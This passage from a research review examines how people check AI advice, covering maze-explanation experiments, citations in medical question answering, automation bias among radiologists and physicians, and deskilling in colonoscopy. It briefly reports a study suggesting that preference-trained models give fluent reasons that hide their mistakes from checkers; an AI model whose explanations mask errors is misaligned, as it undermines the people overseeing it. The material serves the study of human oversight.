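In their main example, an AI system has to decide whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", the person must either trust it or search the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. She accepts the answers that pass this check and searches only the mazes where the drawn route fails. The pair can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is, because its mistakes add little more to her work than the time it takes to spot them.

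Fok and Weld compare the route drawn through a maze to a certificate in computer science. For a group of problems called NP-complete, every known general method of finding a solution can take exponentially long, but a proposed solution, the certificate, is quick to check. One such problem is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible colourings, but if it has 200 links, a person can check a finished colouring by comparing only 200 pairs of points. The comparison with mazes is loose, since a computer can solve a maze quickly, but a person can still follow a drawn route through a large maze faster than they can find one.

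A certificate of this kind can prove only one of the two answers. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none, because another route may work. If the AI correctly says there is no way out, it has no route to show, and the person would have to search the whole maze to confirm the answer. Radiologists face the same problem when a tool finds no bleed.

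Small changes to the question can also remove the advantage of checking. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that drawing a route to the recommended exit would not help much, because it doesn't show how far away the others are. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but the person would still have to trust that these routes were the shortest.

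A partial check can still be useful. Fok and Weld suggest that a maze route drawn 90% of the way to the exit might save enough work to improve the human-AI pair's performance. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers some indirect support. In its two experiments, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. However, the researchers left the explanations incomplete to make people think harder, so the reduction may not be due to easier checking.

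### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats overreliance as a choice about effort. A person can accept the AI's answer, work out her own, or use the AI's explanation to check its answer. She weighs, perhaps unconsciously, the effort each option takes against what she expects to gain from being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

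An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose that a right answer is worth 15 minutes of effort to someone, that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that solving or checking always reveals the truth. Accepting every answer is then worth 12 minutes (80% of 15). If a hard maze takes 5 minutes to solve, solving it is worth only 10 (15 − 5), so she does better to accept. Now suppose the AI highlights its route, which takes half a minute to check. She spends that half-minute on every maze and solves the one in five where the route fails:

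15 − 0.5 − (0.2 × 5) = 13.5

Checking is now her best option. If the AI instead gives written directions that take 4 minutes to trace, checking is worth only 10, and her best option is again to accept the AI's answer without checking. On an easy maze that takes half a minute to solve, solving it herself is worth 14.5, and she doesn't need an explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found a similar pattern in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route that went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

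In the first experiment, people who saw only the AI's answer overrelied on it more often on medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route made no detectable difference on easy or medium mazes. On hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too.

The researchers then replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". These contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze step by step. Overreliance was higher than with highlighting on both medium and hard mazes, and no different from having no explanation. This is the most useful comparison for the theory, because the task and the content of the explanation stayed the same and only the effort of checking changed.

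In a small exploratory experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, although each was shown only three. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

The last experiment measured how much people valued the explanations. People could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice until it stabilized. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

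These experiments are good evidence that people will use an easy check when they have one. They are much weaker evidence that real AI systems can supply one, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly impossible route. When a real system misreads a scan, there is no impossible route to reveal the error. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI that developers have few techniques for producing explanations that take substantially less work to check than doing the task by hand.

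Vasconcelos and colleagues had also run two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped both early because they saw no large effect. They attributed this to people being able to skim even the longer passages for key words, which meant the version intended to be hard was not. Many participants reported skimming, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

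Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found almost the opposite of what the maze experiments found. They showed 200 people feature-importance explanations, which reduced overreliance when decisions were easy. The benefit disappeared as decisions became harder, and the explanations may have increased overreliance when decisions were hardest.

The two results are consistent because their explanations let people check different things. People can see that a line through a maze crosses a wall without knowing the way out. But to see that an AI has given too much weight to one feature, they usually have to know roughly what the right answer is. Explanations are therefore more helpful on hard tasks only if checking stays easy while solving gets harder.

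The cost-benefit account also matches how people describe their work with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or the AI had done well before. One user would have an agent write some code, look at a few functions and carry on without reading the rest. But users also described lapses they had not noticed at the time, which are hard to explain as choices.

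Making checking easier also doesn't always lead people to catch more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

### How well the theory fits the evidence

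Fok and Weld support their theory with a table of 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier experiments. They judge that 24 of the explanations did not allow verification and five did. In 21 of the 24 cases without verification, the person and the AI did no better together than the better of the two did alone. In the other three they did do better, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing. In all five cases with verification, the person and the AI did better together than either did alone. The tasks in those five were trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

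The split is perfect, but Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they report no independent ratings. Some of these decisions could have gone the other way. For example, two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons from the AI. Fok and Weld classify the reasons as verifiable in the experiment where people could interact with the AI, and as unverifiable in the other. This distinction may be sound, but someone who did not know the results might not have made it.

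The successful tasks also have definite answers that a person can look up or demonstrate, while many of the failures involved predicting outcomes such as loan defaults or reoffending. The table therefore cannot separate the effect of a verifiable explanation from that of an easier kind of task. The comparison between highlighted routes and written directions separates them better, but it measured overreliance, not whether the pair outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone.

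Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, dispute the theory itself. They point out that software computes an explanation from the details of the case and the AI's prediction, so the explanation adds no new information. A perfectly rational person who had all those details would gain nothing from it. Explanations can help real people because they overlook things. An explanation might direct a doctor's attention to a detail on a scan, or a warning that the model is unreliable might lead her to use her own knowledge of the patient, but neither would show whether the answer was right. Guo and colleagues conclude that verifiability corresponds to usefulness only where the explanation itself reveals the answer.

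They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and showing similar reviews raised it by 8, although neither lets a reader verify the answer. Heat maps that highlighted random words still raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlighting cannot direct attention to the right words, so the gain more likely came from people following the AI more often, which helps on this task because the AI is much more accurate than they are. When people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues attribute this to people's own judgements already containing nearly all the useful information in the explanations.

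The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Guo and colleagues ask whether people decide better with an explanation than without one. Fok and Weld ask whether a person and an AI together decide better than either does alone, and by that standard the hotel-review explanations failed. Guo and colleagues are right that an explanation can be useful without being a proof. But if a hospital wants its radiologists to catch the errors of a tool that is as good as they are, getting them to follow the tool more often will not help.

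### From proofs to matters of taste

An AI system can make its answers far more checkable on some tasks than on others. The table lists some tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | What the AI can show | What a check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof in a formal language | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
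| Answering a factual question | A quotation from a trusted source | The source contains the answer | Whether the source is right |
| Writing a program | Tests that the program passes | It works in the tested cases | Whether it works in other cases |
| Reading a scan | A highlighted region | Something is visible there | Whether it is a bleed, and whether the tool missed another |
| Predicting reoffending or survival | The factors that raised the risk | The factors apply to this person | What this person will do or how long she will live |
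| Judging a design | Reasons for preferring it | The design has the features mentioned | Whether they make it better |

The same type of explanation can make an answer easy to check in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld give two examples in which an AI highlights a passage of text. Asked where Albert Einstein was born, the AI highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, which is all the reader needs to check the answer. Asked whether a film review is positive, it highlights praise for the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible, which the reader can discover only by reading the whole review.

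Predictions about people are hard to check for a different reason, because the outcome depends partly on events that have not happened yet. A judge can check that a defendant's file is accurate and that the model used it sensibly. But as with Fok and Weld's two identical loan applications, the judge cannot tell from the file whether a prediction of reoffending is right. With matters of taste, even waiting does not help, because no later event will show which answer was correct.

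The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues, whose work Fok and Weld draw on, had studied a similar range of tasks in human groups. They called a solution demonstrable if someone who has it can show the others that it is right. On mathematical puzzles, a group needed only one member with the right answer, as long as the others knew enough to recognise it. Demonstration also requires shared concepts, enough information to settle the question, and a member with the time, ability and motivation to explain the solution. Whether an answer can be checked therefore depends on who is checking it as well as on the task.

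Passing a test proves only what the test covers, so software can be harder to check than people often assume, even though it can be run. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) gives an example from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. An AI system wrote programs that reproduced all the examples, and so passed every visible test, in 106 of 120 puzzles. At most 68 of those led to the right answer on the new case. Many different rules fit a few examples, and the examples do not show which one the designer had in mind.

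Tests for ordinary software have the same weakness. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes them as proxies for correctness that may not suit the task or the user's expertise. A customer who wants a booking website may not be able to tell whether the tests cover the situations she cares about.

Without good tests, a reviewer has to read the code and work out what it should do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that this takes far more effort than clicking "approve". On the cost-benefit account, the errors that checking prevents have to justify the effort. The paper concludes that verification must take less effort than uncritical acceptance, which is too strict because no real check takes less effort than a click.

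A more capable AI's answers are not necessarily easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models' reasons help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They divided answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether a reader who saw only the answer judged it correctly. For each group, they measured how often readers who also saw the model's reasons judged correctly, then averaged the four rates. A reader who accepts every answer scores 50%, however accurate the model is.

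Across seven models and five sets of questions on mathematics and general knowledge, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training models to produce responses people prefer makes all their reasons more fluent and removes cues that would expose mistakes. More accurate models may also make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, and the grouping can only partly correct for this.

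Adding information from outside the original answer helped readers catch errors, but rewriting the model's reasons in a different style or adding expressions of confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an external fact-check. Most of the readers were language models, chosen because their judgements agreed moderately well with those of 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without the model's reasons and 80.9% with them.

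### What a citation verifies

Citations seem to make a language model's answers practical to check, because the reader can compare the answer with the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how physicians use citations. They built a system called CORA that searches medical texts, answers a question from the passages it finds and lists the ones it used.

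Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, making 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They were still no more accurate than CORA, so they did not achieve complementary performance.

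The table shows what happened when only the physician or only CORA was right at first. It separates cases where the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer from cases where she thought none did.

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept her own right answer (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
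| None supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Physicians were much more willing to switch to CORA's answer when its citations seemed to support it. When the citations seemed unsupportive, they almost always resisted wrong advice, but they also ignored most of the right advice. When a citation seemed supportive, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong (65%), almost as often as they switched when it was right (77%).

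They had reason to give some weight to apparent support. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supportive citation and 65.8% of the time otherwise. Among the disagreements in the table, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases with apparent support. A physician who always deferred in these cases would usually have been right, but would have missed all 23 of CORA's errors.

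The figures for resisting wrong advice are based on only 23 and 25 decisions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (17% to 53% with apparent support and 79% to 100% without it). The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but its true size is uncertain.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Subtle mistakes by CORA may also have both come with convincing citations and left physicians unsure. The study therefore cannot show that apparent support caused physicians to give up right answers. It also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that simply had a second chance to think, so it is unclear how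 much of the overall improvement came from the citations.

Chanda and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in AI answers. To test how citations affect physicians' decisions, they propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that contradict them, passages merely on the same subject, and no passages at all.

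A citation lets a reader verify that a passage exists and what it contains, but she has to check separately whether the answer follows from it. Suppose CORA recommends a cream for a patient with a red face and cites a guideline that recommends the cream for rosacea. The passage confirms that the cream is a treatment for rosacea, but the physician still has to check whether the patient has rosacea and whether the cream suits the patient better than the alternatives. Seeing the right disease and drug in the source may make her feel that she has already done so.

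## How much expertise does a checker need?

Three kinds of knowledge help people correct an AI system. The first is knowledge of the task. A physician has to know some dermatology to notice that a guideline on rosacea does not fit a patient. The second is knowledge of where the tool tends to fail, such as on scans from a machine its developers never used. The third is the checker's knowledge of which cases she is likely to get wrong herself.

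People can have one kind without the others. A senior radiologist may know nothing about how a new tool behaves, while the engineer who tested it may know its error rate on every type of scanner but be unable to read a scan. Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the tool can each help a checker tell wrong recommendations from right ones, which raises d′ in signal detection terms. Self-knowledge helps the checker decide how suspicious a recommendation must look before they override the AI in a particular case.

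### Knowing the task

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how well experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that was supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the average percentage of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

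| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy was within three points of each other. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high, which in a clinic could send healthy women for further tests.

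Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but not how often this happens in practice. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gap between the two columns may combine help from right suggestions with harm from wrong ones.

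In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten people who read breast scans for Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, they typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39% when they used the AI. The study was small and the researchers deliberately chose many cases on which the AI erred, but the readers were professionals, and missing prompts still misled them.

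Experience also helped in other experiments, though by different amounts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the wall of an artery, on brain scans. On some scans, the AI had raised a false alarm by marking a harmless variation in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 when they saw the false alarm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

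Before they saw the AI's marks, the inexperienced readers were as good as the very experienced ones at recognising that these scans were unremarkable, but they were less able to keep to that judgement when the AI disagreed. Experience may therefore protect people partly by giving them grounds for confidence, as well as by improving their first answers. This explanation is tentative because there were only 30 readings per group.

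Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, found a smaller difference between 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, its advice lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds in 32.7% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19.3%. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but each participant saw only three examinations, often on a phone or a home computer, so the study had little chance of detecting a modest difference.

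Specialists can also rely too little on AI. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators involving hundreds of professional radiologists. The AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists with access to it did no better on average than those without. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement.

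The radiologists also treated the AI's opinion as more independent of their own than it was. If a faint shadow makes both a radiologist and the tool suspect pneumonia, she may count the tool's agreement as a second piece of evidence, even though both are reacting to the same shadow. Moehring found that this double-counting made radiologists' decisions worse when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists do not learn from years of reading scans how to combine their own opinion with one based on the same image.

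### Training in AI literacy

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual reference works. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

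Three physicians graded the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

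The loss for a physician who read a planted error was probably larger than 14 points. Half of the cases in the second group carried unaltered advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT. Lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to explain the loss. The trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant mistakes that trained doctors should be able to identify.

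The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians immune to wrong advice. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial did not measure whether it helped. The course prevented almost half of the damage if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but none if they would also have lost 14. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, then give some in each group right advice and others wrong advice. A further group with no AI would show how much of the 14-point gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much came from right advice helping.

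There is a reason to expect only limited benefit from general AI literacy. A course can teach that language models make fluent mistakes, but this is true of every recommendation a physician will see, so it does not tell her which ones to doubt. She may simply become readier to override the AI, and lose some good advice along with the bad. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested cues given alongside the recommendations instead.)

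### Learning where a tool fails

A radiologist who knows which conditions a particular tool reads well can leave those to the tool and concentrate on the rest. Gérard Cachon, an operations researcher at Wharton, calls this a "third skill", in addition to reviewing and correcting the AI's work.

One way to teach checkers when to accept a tool's answer is to show them its actual failures. For example, a hospital could run its bleed detector on 300 old scans with confirmed diagnoses. Trainees would see each scan with the tool's answer, decide whether to accept it, and then see the confirmed diagnosis. The instructor could group the mistakes to show patterns, such as most of the missed bleeds being close to the skull. The trainees would then check the tool's answers on scans they had never seen.

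Those new scans are the real test, since trainees could simply remember the old ones. Training can transfer to new cases only if the tool's errors follow a pattern that the checker can recognize in a new scan, and if the tool keeps making the same kinds of mistake. A software update may make a lesson about bleeds near the skull out of date, and trainees who still apply it will then override correct answers. Trainees can also apply the lesson too broadly. If the tool misses one in ten bleeds near the skull, someone who rejects every negative result in that area will be wrong far more often than right.

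Telling people about each error as it happens is a simpler form of this training, but a recent experiment suggests it may not be enough. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong on purpose. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost ten points.

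Participants still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%), and they rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). They could tell right from wrong advice somewhat (d′ of about 1) but were reluctant to reject it (c of about +0.5), which is surprising when more than half of the recommendations were wrong. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the session, and it fell in only one of the two sets of cases.

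However, the experiment is not a fair test of failure-based training. Participants had no examples to study beforehand, and the totals include decisions they made before they had much feedback. The researchers planted the errors in a fixed order, so there may have been no pattern to learn beyond the fact that the AI was often wrong. The experiment also had no group without feedback, and such a group might have accepted even more wrong advice. A comparison between trained and untrained checkers is still needed to test whether lessons about a real tool's weaknesses carry over to new patients.

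Experience with a tool at work is a poor substitute for such training. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians used it routinely but didn't recognise how badly it performed, because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. An individual checker can't know what to look out for until somebody has collected the outcomes of many cases.

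A short run of experience with a tool can be misleading. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the supposed AI's first ten answers were all right, but it was right on only 70% of the remaining mammograms. A tool with 70% accuracy would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time. A tool with 95% accuracy would do so about 60% of the time, so a new user of a good tool can easily go through her first week without seeing it fail.

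### Judging one's own limits

A checker has to know her own weaknesses as well as the tool's. Suppose a radiologist is right on 95% of ordinary scans but only 60% of scans with unusual anatomy, while a tool is right on 90% of both. Of every 100 scans, 80 are ordinary and 20 are unusual. If she always follows her own judgement, she gets 88 right (76 + 12). If she always follows the tool, she gets 90. If she trusts herself on ordinary scans and the tool on unusual ones, she gets 94 (76 + 18). But if she believes she is equally good at both kinds, she has no reason to divide them this way. She can get 94 right without becoming a better radiologist if she learns to judge when she is likely to be wrong.

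A checker's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether the AI is right. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* compared experienced and inexperienced clinicians diagnosing autism with and without AI support. Their diagnoses were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track whether the AI was right. They tended to feel more confident with the AI than without it, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .058). A clinician who checks only when she feels unsure would therefore miss many of the AI's errors.

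Radiology residents had a similar problem in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. They gave several reasons for changing their rating of a mammogram after seeing the AI's output, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Their main reason for changing only their confidence in a rating was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. In those cases, the AI may have made them more confident without making them look at the image again.

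People can overrate or underrate their own judgement. The radiologists in Moehring's study gave their own opinions too much weight, while the inexperienced readers of brain scans abandoned sound judgements when the AI raised a false alarm. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted the AI less on cases they thought would be hard to diagnose without it. That might be wise if the AI was also less accurate on those cases, but otherwise they were discounting its advice where they needed it most.

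Telling all staff to trust themselves more, or less, would therefore help some and harm others. A hospital could instead have each radiologist read a set of scans without AI, then show her how accurate she and the tool were on each kind of scan in the set. This would also show whether her unaided skill was changing.

### Losing the skill by using the tool

A checker can find what a tool has missed only if she can still find it without the tool. If people who use AI get less practice at looking for themselves, they may gradually lose the expertise that checking requires. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

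The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box around anything in the video that looks like a growth. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. According to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), the centres then used the date of each examination to decide whether it would be done with AI. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

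Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Two of them told GI & Hepatology News that they saw the decline in several centres and among most of the 19 endoscopists, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If using the software caused the fall, then in every 100 unaided colonoscopies, doctors missed adenomas in about six patients in whom they would previously have found them.

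The study was observational, and the fall may have had another cause. The assignment by date began only after the software arrived, so it does not make the patients seen before then comparable to those seen after. Sánchez notes that seasonal variation, longer-term trends or a change in the mix of patients could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Even if the software was the cause, doctors may have looked less carefully on days when they had no help, rather than lost skill.

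Later studies have not found the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before and while they used detection software, and after the researchers took it away. They did 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The table shows the percentage in which they found at least one polyp (a growth in the bowel) of 5 mm or more.

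| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Only the inexperienced group's rise with AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly worse after using the software than before. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. That interval is compatible with a small decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. But the two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian endoscopists estimated each polyp's size by eye.

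Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the disagreement. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies during a period when they were using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Their hospital installed software in half of its examination rooms, so its doctors worked with and without AI over the same period, as in Poland. Among 4,712 matched patients over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates seemed to improve. But the study covered a single centre, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may get better over three years anyway, which could hide some loss caused by the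 software.

Okumura himself concludes in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), a response to critics, that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and method to settle the matter. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to measure their doctors' unaided performance, but it does not establish that using AI makes experienced doctors worse. A short-term drop in attention on days without AI would explain the figures just as well as a loss of skill would, and the two problems would need different remedies.

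### Who should get the tool?

Inexperience makes people easy to mislead, but it also gives them more to gain from good advice. In Norway, software helped the inexperienced endoscopists but made no detectable difference to the experienced ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the experienced doctors may have been less willing to use it effectively, and some participants found its alert sound disturbing. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* reports that trainees at another hospital found adenomas in 51.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% without it, though the sample was small.

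The evidence that novices lose most from wrong advice is more consistent than the evidence that they gain most from right advice. In Rainey and colleagues' study, right advice raised the accuracy of qualified radiographers by 14.7 points and that of students by 13.0. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed chest X-rays to 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments, from general practitioners to specialists. When doctors had missed a subtle collapsed lung, a correct AI alert led them to order a CT scan in 62.2% of cases, and the AI's output increased CT orders at every level of seniority. The researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so their results cannot show how much harm a wrong alert would have done.

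Novices and experts working with an accurate tool can have similar overall accuracy even if the experts do much better when the tool is wrong. Suppose the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had used a tool that was right 95% of the time, and had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment. The inexperienced group would have rated 76.7% of mammograms correctly and the very experienced group 80.5%. On the mammograms where the tool was wrong, the very experienced group would have been right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group. A hospital manager who saw only the overall scores might reasonably decide that a difference of four points was not worth the higher salaries.

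A hospital that wants to raise average performance therefore has good reason to give the tool to its least experienced staff, and Pedersen and colleagues recommend that trainees and early-career endoscopists get detection software first. But if the hospital also counts on those trainees to catch the software's errors, it is relying on the people least able to do so. It also can't assume that they will learn the necessary skill by using the software. When the Norwegian trainees went back to working without it, they were no better at finding polyps than before they had used it, after adjustment for differences between patients.

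## Why do capable people accept wrong suggestions unchecked?

People can know enough to catch an AI system's error and still let it through. They may want to save effort, or trust the tool because it has been right before. They may start from its answer instead of their own, stop paying attention, run out of time, or feel uncomfortable contradicting it. More expertise will not necessarily solve any of these problems, and a solution to one may not help with another.

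### Taking the chatbot's answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. People who slow down can often solve such puzzles, and checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic.

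Participants tried seven puzzles, and some of them could consult ChatGPT on each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer on some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer on others, always with a short rationale. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without access to ChatGPT solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was right and 31.5% of those where it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and then adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

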